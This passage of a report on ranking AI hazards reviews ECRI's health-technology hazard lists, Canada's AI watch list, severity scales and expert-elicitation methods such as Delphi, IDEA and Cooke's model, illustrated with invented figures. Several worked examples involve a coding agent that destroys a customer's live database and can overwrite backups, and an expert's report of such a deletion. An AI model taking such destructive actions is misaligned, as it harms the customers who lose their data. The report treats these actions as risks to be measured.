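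AI topped ECRI's list of health technology hazards in both 2025 and 2026, but the two entries are different hazards, so we can't tell from their rankings whether either became more dangerous. The top entry in ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* was "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies", which is broad enough to cover diagnosis, documentation and appointment scheduling. The top entry in 2026 was the misuse of chatbots. For that entry, ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots and excluded those designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

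There is no correct breadth for an entry, but the purpose of the ranking can help determine how broad to make it. If the aim is to decide what to do first, it makes sense to group hazards that the same measure would reduce. For example, lost databases and lost files should be one entry if a single confirmation step would prevent both, while missed emergencies and wrong doses should be separate entries if preventing the first requires a chatbot that recognises urgent symptoms and preventing the second requires a dose checker.

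If the aim is to find the largest hazard, the entries should be roughly similar in breadth, and the organisation should regroup its existing estimates to see which positions depend on the grouping. Regrouping takes an afternoon, so it is feasible even if, as Morgan and colleagues suspect, agencies lack the resources or patience to run several full ranking exercises. Other design choices also affect the ranking. Konisky examined comparative risk projects, in which American states and cities ranked environmental problems, and found that differences in project design profoundly affected the results even though the projects generally followed a common framework.

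### Causes, capabilities and harms

Some lists mix things that cannot be ranked against each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, puts competition between developers, dangerous capabilities and fraud on the same list of 24. Competition causes harm indirectly, as when it leads a company to release a coding agent before testing it properly and the agent may then destroy a customer's data.

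If competition has its own entry, the list counts the harm from rushed releases twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that rushed releases cause 10 of the 20 units of harm from destroyed data and 30 of the 100 units from wrong medical advice. Competition then scores 40, and the three entries add up to 160 units when only 120 units of harm occurred. The score for competition also depends on how many other hazards the analyst traced back to it, so examining voice-clone fraud as well might move competition up the list without revealing any new harm.

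A list that includes both a capability and the attack it enables also has two entries for one danger. For example, a model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen harms people only if someone uses it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, finds that current approaches focus on capabilities and that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

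One solution is to write out the chain from cause to harm and rank only one link in it. For the biological weapon, the chain might be competition, a release with weak safeguards, a model that answers an attacker's questions, an attack, and deaths. The list would include only the model that answers such questions, which is a hazard in ECRI's sense. Causes can go in a separate column of the risk register. If "rushed release" appeared next to eight hazards, that would be a good reason to work on it, even though it has no rank of its own.

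ECRI doesn't always keep to this. The tenth hazard on its 2023 list was the underreporting of device problems, which harms patients only by letting other hazards persist.

### How ECRI chooses its top ten

After the nominations, staff from ECRI's many departments and a group of outside advisers review the topics and each vote for their top ten. An internal committee then studies the votes, debates the merits of each topic and makes the final selection, as ECRI's *Top 10 Health Tech Hazards for 2023* explains. The committee can therefore overrule the vote. The brief for 2026 lists six criteria:

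| Criterion | What ECRI asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | How likely is the hazard to cause serious injury or death? |
| Frequency | How likely is the hazard, and does it occur often? |
| Breadth | Will many facilities experience it, or could its consequences spread to many people? |
| Insidiousness | Is it hard to recognise, and could it lead to further errors before anyone corrects it? |
| Public profile | Is it likely to attract publicity, or has it become a focus for regulators? |
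| Preventability | Can people take practical steps now to prevent it or reduce the risk? |

Preventability is required, but any one of the other five criteria can be enough to justify including a hazard. In ranked order, the 2026 list is:

1. Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare
2. Unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information
3. Substandard and falsified medical products
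4. Failures to communicate recalls of home diabetes devices
5. Misconnections of syringes or tubing to patient lines
6. Too little use of medication safety technology around surgery
7. Inadequate cleaning instructions for devices
8. Cybersecurity risks from old medical devices
9. Technology set-ups that prompt unsafe clinical workflows
10. Poor water quality during instrument sterilisation

ECRI acknowledges that its list reflects its judgement about what needs attention now, not just how frequent or severe a hazard is. The order therefore doesn't follow proven harm. Patients have died because someone connected a feeding tube to a vein, but that hazard is fifth. ECRI's published case for putting chatbots first rests mostly on how many people use them and on wrong answers that sound expert. ECRI also warns that a hazard that has dropped off the list may not have gone away.

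### Testing the criteria

Hazards qualify easily because meeting one optional criterion can be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five optional criteria independently admits 20% of candidates. About 33% (0.8⁵) would fail all five, and the other two thirds would get through. Wrong medical advice could qualify on breadth, voice-clone fraud on frequency, destroyed data on publicity and the biological weapon on severity. This rule is sensible for filtering, when the worst mistake is to discard a hazard that is extreme in one respect. It can't rank the remaining hazards, a task ECRI leaves to its committee.

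Scoring hazards on public profile brings back the media bias of the incident databases, because hazards that journalists already cover score higher. ECRI has some reason to include this criterion, since its readers run hospitals, which bad publicity can damage. ECRI also mentioned reputational harm as a factor in its 2023 account. But damage to a hospital's reputation is a different harm from injury to its patients, and a combined ranking doesn't show which of the two put a hazard near the top.

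Other health bodies also consider publicity. *Priority setting for health technology assessments*, a review of 12 frameworks from 11 agencies, found 59 different criteria, some of them about controversy. *Navigating the future* (García Martí, Stacco and colleagues, 2025) describes a Latin American policy forum where participants ranked clinical impact, local needs, cost and burden of disease as the main criteria. They also considered media impact and political priority relevant, among other factors. An AI company could record publicity in a separate column for its press office and leave it out of the ranking.

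Requiring hazards to be preventable produces a ranking of where to act rather than of what is most dangerous. A strict test might exclude wrong medical advice, the largest hazard in the first section's invented example, because the best affordable measure removes only 5% of the harm. ECRI's test is looser, since raising awareness can count as prevention, but it would still exclude a hazard that nobody knows how to reduce, which may be the one that most needs research. An organisation could avoid this by ranking hazards by danger first, using preventability only to choose what to do, and keeping a separate list of serious hazards with no known remedy.

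Several of ECRI's criteria overlap. Severity and frequency both take likelihood into account, and a frequent hazard usually affects many facilities, so it also scores high for breadth. This overlap would distort a ranking based on total scores. In an invented example, voice-clone fraud scores 2 for severity and 4 for frequency, while destroyed data scores 4 and 2, so they tie at 6. If breadth repeats the frequency scores, fraud ranks first by 10 to 8, even though breadth has added no new information about either hazard. One way to find such overlaps is to score all the candidates and look for pairs of criteria whose scores nearly always rise and fall together.

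Insidiousness is probably the most useful of the six criteria for AI. It gives more weight to hazards that people fail to notice, which incident databases miss, so it counteracts the bias that public profile adds.

### Asking a panel to choose the criteria

An organisation might prefer to let experts choose the criteria. *Prioritisation criteria for the selection of new diagnostic technologies for evaluation* (Plüddemann, Heneghan and colleagues, 2010) did this with a two-round Delphi survey. In the first round, 26 experts from government, universities, industry and health services rated the importance of 18 possible criteria from 1 to 7. A criterion was classed as high priority if at least 70% of the experts gave it a 6 or 7, intermediate if 50% to 69% did, and moderate otherwise. In the second round, 24 of the experts said whether they agreed with each classification, and a smaller panel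 then reviewed the answers.

At least 70% of participants agreed with the placement of 16 of the 18 criteria. They disagreed most about where to rank how common a disease is, and only 54% agreed with placing it in the intermediate group. Some wanted it higher because a test for a common disease affects the health system most. Others wanted it lower because they thought it wasn't a useful reason on its own. Plüddemann and colleagues add that a test for an uncommon disease, such as pancreatic cancer, may still be very important. A panel on AI would probably have the same disagreement about how to rank frequent small harms against rare catastrophes.

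Relevance to government policy had the lowest average rating, 4.2, compared with 6.5 for the effect on illness and death. Some experts objected that political pressure can skew official priorities, although those from government rated the criterion as more important than many other experts did. It still made the final list of 16 criteria, which had seven in the high group and nine in an intermediate group that had absorbed the moderate group. Two criteria were dropped because each overlapped with another, not because the experts thought them unimportant.

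The result is a checklist on which an agency answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions. It is a reasonable reminder of what to consider, but it has no weights, so it can't rank two tests that meet different criteria within the same group. A panel allowed to rate everything as important will probably do so, so an AI company that wanted a short list could ask each expert to choose only six criteria.

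### How Canada chose five AI issues

Canada's Drug Agency, a government-funded adviser to the country's governments on drugs and health technology, used a workshop instead. The agency's *2025 Watch List* (2025) names five AI technologies and five AI issues that could shape Canadian healthcare over the next five years. Staff searched medical literature, news and industry reports for candidates, with help from five outside advisers, four of whom declared interests such as work with AI companies. They found about 30 items, then merged, split and removed some.

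The agency invited 19 people to a half-day online workshop in November 2024, and 17 attended. Five were patients or caregivers. Most of the others were clinicians, managers and officials, and one was a computer scientist. The agency also approached Indigenous organisations but could not involve them, which it calls a major limitation.

Participants ranked the candidates individually before the workshop. They then met in three small groups, where each person explained their highest and lowest choices. Facilitators combined the groups' draft rankings, and everyone discussed the result until they reached a consensus on the final choice.

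The five issues were privacy and data security; liability and accountability; data availability, quality and bias; data sovereignty and governance; and environmental costs. Canada's Drug Agency numbers them but says the fifth is no less important than the first. Three of the five are about data, and if the staff had merged them before the workshop, the list would have had room for two other issues.

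Participants discussed one of the rejected issues, clinicians' overreliance on AI, at length. Some thought it was a top issue and cited a rural service whose staff stopped using an AI tool after finding that it was wrong. Others felt that overreliance was hard to measure and perhaps too early to worry about. One health worker expected colleagues to adapt to AI as they had adapted to CT scanners. Here, the difficulty of measuring overreliance was an argument for leaving it out, whereas ECRI would consider a problem a stronger candidate if it were hard to recognise.

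The list was also soon out of date. The advisers had recommended broad categories of technology because the field moves fast, but AI agents emerged as a new category during the project, too late for the workshop to consider them. The agency's next list, the *2026 Watch List* (2026), was about regenerative medicine.

### Six criteria for AI hazards

An AI company could keep the useful parts of these methods by using six criteria: severity, likelihood, growth in exposure, difficulty of noticing, reversibility and tractability. Each criterion needs an anchor, something two people could measure separately and agree on. The table gives an anchor for each, with invented values for two of the running examples.

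| Criterion | Anchor | Wrong medical advice (invented) | Destroyed data (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Level of a typical case on a fixed scale | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood | Harms in the past year, corrected for reporting probability | 1,200 | 200 |
| Growth in exposure | Uses this year divided by uses last year | 2 | 4 |
| Difficulty of noticing | Share of planted errors that users miss in a test | 70% | 10% |
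| Reversibility | Share of cases still not repaired after 30 days | 60% | 25% |
| Tractability | Share of harm that the best affordable measure removes | 5% | 80% |

To measure how hard each hazard is to notice, the company could show volunteers a set of medical answers, some with a deliberate mistake, and count the mistakes they miss. For the coding agent, it could remove files from a test project and see whether the owner notices within a day.

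The anchors also help to prevent double counting. Likelihood covers the past year, so the company can multiply it by growth in exposure to forecast next year's harms without counting that growth twice. If the harm rate stays the same, the forecast is 2,400 cases of harmful medical advice and 800 of destroyed data. Severity should describe the harm before anyone repairs it, because reversibility covers the repair. The likelihood figure already corrects for harms that go unreported because people miss them, so difficulty of noticing should count only the extra damage that builds up while nobody notices.

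Tractability should stay out of any score for danger. It belongs in the next step, when the company decides where to spend its money.

These anchors suit accidents in common products. For the biological weapon, likelihood has to be an expert's estimate of the probability over a stated period, and growth in the number of chatbot users can't be used to measure growth in exposure.

### Building a severity scale

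Severity is the hardest criterion to anchor because one scale has to cover deaths, money, lost data and distress. Some databases rate these harms separately. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates each of 1,498 incidents from 0 to 5 on the direct, indirect and inferred severity of ten types of harm, giving 30 ratings per incident. Separate ratings preserve detail, but anyone who wants a single ranking still has to compare a 3 for financial loss with a 3 for physical injury, and that comparison works only if the two are equally bad.

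*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines its levels of harm by number of deaths, then converts them into equivalent amounts of other harms, such as money. It calculates the upper limits of the six levels by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21. Before rounding, the first limit is 21 deaths, the second is 714 (21 × 34), the third is about 39,000 and the fourth is about 3.5 million. The examples range from a bad multi-car crash or a $20 million theft to a third world war.

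That range suits a study of threats to society. A typical company would find nearly all its own incidents in the lowest level, where a lost afternoon's work and a fatal crash would look the same. It needs more levels at the bottom, as in this invented scale:

| Level (all thresholds invented) | Deaths | Serious injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 0 | 1 to 9 | $1 million to under $10 million |
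| 3 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 99 | $10 million to under $100 million |
| 4 | 10 to 999 | 100 to 9,999 | $100 million to under $10 billion |
| 5 | 1,000 to 99,999 | 10,000 to 999,999 | $10 billion to under $1 trillion |
| 6 | 100,000 or more | 1 million or more | $1 trillion or more |

Each level starts exactly where the one below it stops, so that no loss falls between levels. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has such a gap, with no level for a loss of $50 billion.

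The scale also treats one death as equivalent to ten serious injuries or $10 million at every level. People will disagree about that rate, and an organisation should choose its own, but a fixed rate at least makes the judgement visible. It also lets assessors add together different harms from one event. For example, five deaths and a loss of $60 million are each at level 3, but together they are equivalent to $110 million, which is level 4.

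Harms that are hard to count tend to score too low. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a framework on several incidents, including one of psychological harm and one of cumulative deepfakes. Neither reached level 4 in any category of harm, although regulators had treated both as severe. A company could reduce this problem by tying distress to events it can count, for example by treating a suicide as a death and a psychiatric admission as a serious injury.

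Part of the difficulty was that each interaction did little harm on its own, so the framework had to group interactions before they counted as severe. A scale for ranking hazards has to be defined for either one case or a year's total. In an invented example, one voice-clone fraud that costs a family $20,000 is level 1, while 10,000 such frauds in a year cost $200 million, which is level 4. Either is reasonable to score, but if the company bases severity on the year's total and then multiplies it by the number of cases, it counts those cases twice.

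A scale should also measure only one thing. The scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* puts an irreversible action that affects only the user at level 3, and any effect on another party at level 4. An agent that wiped its user's only copy of a database would therefore rank below one that sent a trivial email to a stranger. That order may help judge how far an attack got, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the agent did.

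Finally, a near miss needs two ratings, one for the harm it caused and one for the harm it could have caused. In another of the tests in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a vulnerability in a platform for AI agents had caused harm at level 2 or 3 but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. The potential harm matters more for a list of hazards, but it needs a limit because almost any fault could conceivably lead to a death. The company could record the worst outcome it would expect in a hundred cases next to the typical one.

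## Asking experts with the Delphi method

Several criteria in the previous section need numbers that no records provide, such as the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, so an organisation has to ask experts. How it asks them affects their answers. In an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker can sway the others, and people who have stated an opinion aloud are often reluctant to change it.

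Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Its anonymous rounds reduce both pressures.

### The procedure

The organiser first recruits a panel. Written entry rules, such as two years of work on AI risk, stop the organiser from just inviting friends. A mix of backgrounds makes it less likely that everyone shares a blind spot. To rank the four hazards in this report, a company would want doctors, software engineers, fraud investigators and biologists.

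The next step is to define the items. Each question should specify the event, the people affected and the period, so that differences between the experts' answers don't come from different readings of the question. In a test described in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), language models played the experts. The briefing for a question about ransomware said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but most of the panellists started from the product of the two, $165,000. Their answers moved close to those of human experts after the researchers reworded the question.

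In the first round, each expert answers alone, so that they don't copy each other, and gives reasons that the others can learn from later. The organiser then sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names. This way, a junior analyst's argument can count for as much as a professor's, and nobody loses face by changing an answer.

The experts can then revise their answers. In the invented example below, five experts estimate the chance that a company's coding agent will destroy a customer's live database next year. Expert E knows that the agent can also overwrite the backups.

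| All figures invented | A | B | C | D | E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 60% | 10% |
| Second round, if E explains about the backups | 20% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| Second round, if nobody gives reasons | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

When E explains the high estimate, the others learn from it and the median rises. When nobody gives reasons, E sees four much lower answers and moves toward them. The panel then agrees far more closely, but it has learned nothing and lost its best-informed estimate.

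A stopping rule sets the number of rounds in advance, or ends the process once the answers barely change between rounds. Without one, an organiser who wants agreement can keep adding rounds until the dissenters give up. The organiser should also set the consensus threshold before the first round, to avoid choosing a definition of agreement that fits the results. A panel doesn't have to reach the threshold, since the organisation also needs to know if half the experts think a hazard is trivial and half think it is grave.

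Delphi studies are slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### The 2026 study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 experts volunteered or came through professional networks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies.

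The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 24 risks came from an MIT taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity to show how likely each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, discrimination and democratic norms. Two of the ten were:

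| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

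The severity score is the average of the levels, weighted by the points assigned to each. An expert who put 20 points on level 2, 50 on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 10 on level 5 would score the risk at 3.2.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

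| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

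The intervals are for the chance of catastrophe, not for mean severity. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean chance of catastrophe above 10%. Five stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The experts also rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

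### Testing the ranking

The order of the top five means very little, because their scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. If we assume that individual experts' scores for a risk have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the mean with 80 raters is 0.6/√80, or about 0.07, which is more than the gap between first place and fifth. It would be safer to report the five as tied, or to give each a rank interval, as a later section explains.

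The mean also hides the worst outcomes, because it treats each step up the scale as equally large. In an invented example, an expert puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe" for voice-clone fraud, which gives a mean of 3.5. For AI help with a biological weapon, the expert puts 50 on "negligible", 25 on "minor" and 25 on "catastrophic", which gives 2.25. Fraud ranks well above the biological weapon, even though the expert gives the weapon a one in four chance of killing more than a million people. In the real results, competitive dynamics ties for first place on mean severity but comes fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe.

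The "catastrophic" category covers both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion. At the previous section's invented value of $10 million per death, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Experts could therefore give two risks the same chance of catastrophe while having very different amounts of harm in mind.

Some experts seem to have reached the financial threshold for catastrophe by adding up ordinary losses. Several of their comments refer to a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by the five years of the forecast. One expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams had already passed that level. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion if AI put them out of work for a year, and noted that this could happen in a future that was good overall.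 Most readers would not picture cases like these on learning that 18 AI risks have more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

It is also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. One described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so delays their transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that those patients' insurance might not cover, it is hard to say how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula. When Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked in a comment how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them as people build it into everything. An archived copy of the thread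 shows no reply. The objection is serious for environmental harm and inequality, which would be large problems without AI, but weaker for misaligned AI, which has no equivalent without the technology.

The experts chose their fields, so each risk had its own set of raters, and a difference between two risks may only reflect a difference between their raters. Specialists in weapons may be more pessimistic about everything than specialists in fraud, and they may have chosen their field because it worried them. One question avoided this problem because all the experts answered it, picking from the full list up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. But overreliance and unsafe use came 8th by concern and only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may be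 more salient to them, or that the experts had concerns the severity scale didn't fully capture. Overreliance includes trusting AI in a medical emergency, so the rank of wrong medical advice could depend heavily on which question a reader uses.

A small minority of experts can also drive the mean probability. The study asked about harm to AI systems themselves, although its scale did not cover such harm, and 48 people claimed expertise in the subject. If, hypothetically, 43 of them answered 0% and five answered 50%, the mean would be 5.2% and the median zero. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts because the experts had interpreted the question in different ways. They also report that, in judging severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which the headline figures are based on.

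Readers also can't combine the probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

### How the researchers defend it

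Saeri and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that some risks might cross the 10% reference level if the scale were worded slightly differently. They tested the scale on six people who thought aloud as they used it, and decided that an extra level wouldn't add enough precision to justify the extra work. They chose specialists over generalist forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, but acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that the results show what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen.

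These are reasonable defences of the study as a survey of opinion. But the paper also argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, and that argument depends on the 10% being roughly right. The paper supports the figure by noting that its estimates are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, which would still be true if the right figure were 1%. Other experts, cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, though definitions of catastrophe vary between surveys.

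The study's categories are too broad to rank this report's four hazards. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing a chatbot. Under "AI pursuing its own goals", one expert discussed a coding agent that deleted part of a live database, but others might have put that incident under "lack of capability or robustness". A company would need its own panel to rank the entries on its list.

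### Whether Delphi improves accuracy

Researchers can test Delphi's accuracy only on questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments up to that point. Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of separate individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, Delphi panels did better in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of consulting a group.

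Rowe and Wright cautioned that the typical laboratory version differed from the real method. Many experiments used students who answered general-knowledge questions and saw only a median or similar summary between rounds. A panel of specialists who exchange reasons might do better because they have more to teach each other, or worse because specialists in one field have often learned the same things from the same people.

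A later experiment found a smaller advantage for Delphi. *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) tested the four methods on ten factual questions with 227 participants and found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Delphi was as accurate as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates.

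Much of a panel's benefit comes from averaging, which cancels out some individual errors. Further rounds help only if the people who are wrong change their estimates more than the people who are right. That is more likely when the feedback includes reasons, as in the backups example, and when somebody on the panel knows the answer at least roughly. Perhaps nobody knows the chance of a biological attack by 2030, even roughly. The experiments therefore give an organisation a modest reason to prefer Delphi to a meeting, but no reason to trust a panel's probability for an event that has never happened.

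### How a panel can mislead

Agreement among experts is easy to misread. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that seeking consensus can push answers towards averages and general statements, which leave out the conditions experts attach to their judgements. For example, a doctor might think that medical chatbots are fairly safe for adults with minor complaints but dangerous for parents of newborns. A single severity score of 3 would hide that difference. The organiser can prevent some of this loss by splitting an item when the comments show that it covers two different cases.

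The results also depend on how consensus is defined. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as agreed if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it, although a supplement gives the second figure as 50%. They applied no such rule to severity, so the severity ranking is based on averages, not consensus. For the vulnerability of different groups, 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of that difference may come from the scale. Experts who disagree about just how vulnerable a highly vulnerable group is may all have to choose 5, the top rating, while disagreements near the middle of the scale can show up as different ratings.

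Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In a Delphi, experts can anchor on the first-round median or on their own earlier answers. Saeri and colleagues filled in people's previous answers in later rounds to save them work, but this also made it easier to leave the answers unchanged. The two scenarios may have produced anchoring as well. Mitigations lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all 24 risks, a surprisingly narrow range for problems as different as fraud and the energy use of data centres. One expert wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of subtracting a round number such as 5% or 10%. The mitigation scenario didn't specify any measures, so the experts had little else to base the reduction on.

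Whoever summarises the comments can also steer the panel. In this study, the experts saw AI-written summaries alongside the original comments, and one expert responded to a sentence from a summary in their written reasons. This influence is probably stronger in long studies, because few people will read every comment on every risk.

Experts also drop out. In the 2026 study, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. A loss of that size could change the result. Suppose the 58 who left would have given a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the others gave it 12% (both figures are invented). The mean for everyone would be 9.9%, but the mean for those who stayed would be 12%, so the risk would cross the 10% line without anyone changing their mind. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

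The choice of panel may matter more than any of these. Of the experts in the 2026 study who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only 4% of those who gave an employer worked for a leading AI company, although such companies know the most about what unreleased models can do. Lorenz and Fritz discuss a study by Murray and colleagues in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI. The panels answered the same questions about the same five levels of AI ability, but their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. A company that consulted only one panel would have missed this difference. If it has enough experts, it can divide them at random into two panels that never see each other's answers. A large gap between the two would show that the ranking depends on who is on the panel, though a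 small gap wouldn't rule out a bias that both panels share.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", keeps Delphi's two private rounds but lets the experts talk to each other in between. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for Structured Expert Judgement*.

The experts first investigate the question on their own. Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less likely to fix on one number and draw a narrow range around it. For quantities, each expert also says how likely the range is to contain the true value.

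The experts then see each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what evidence could justify the highest and lowest ones. The aim is to share information and check whether everyone has understood the question in the same way, not to reach agreement. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst averages these.

Before averaging the experts' ranges, the analyst usually has to convert them to the same confidence level. In an invented example, an expert's best guess is that a coding agent will destroy 20 databases next year, and the expert is 60% confident that the number will be between 10 and 40. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 20 − 13.3, or about 7, and the upper end becomes 20 + 26.7, or about 47.

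Five minutes of discussion can clear up a misunderstanding that might last through three rounds of written comments. The drawback is that the experts may know who is speaking, so status and confidence can influence them again, though less than in an ordinary meeting because the final answers are private. IDEA also needs small groups, so it would suit a company with eight experts better than a study with 272.

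### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. An organiser might prefer to give more weight to the more accurate ones, but they are hard to identify, and confidence is a poor guide. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it. Even a high correlation would not prove that an expert was accurate, because the group might be wrong.

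Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts instead. Alongside the real questions, they answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For the coding agent, a company could ask how many customers had to restore a database from backup last quarter. The experts answer each question with three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

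These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score compares those expected shares, *p*, with the shares that actually occurred, *s*. It starts from a measure of the gap between them:

**I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)**

With *N* seed questions, the analyst looks up 2*N* × I in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower, which prevents experts from earning a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they can't be wrong.

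Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions, and the cut-off is 0.05. Their misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and so are the answers inside their ranges.

| All figures invented | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
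| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.415 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Weight | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Chance that agents destroy over 1,000 databases next year | 10% | 20% | 60% |

For Expert A, the shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The gap measure is 0.044, and multiplying it by 20 gives 0.89, for a score of 0.83. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but misses six times, when a calibrated expert would miss about once, and so gets zero weight. The panel's estimate is about 13% with Cooke's weights, compared with 30% if all experts were weighted equally.

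*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the model on 33 studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. On an index that combines calibration and information, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from giving narrower ranges, as equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the questions used for checking. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could therefore reasonably keep the weights equal.

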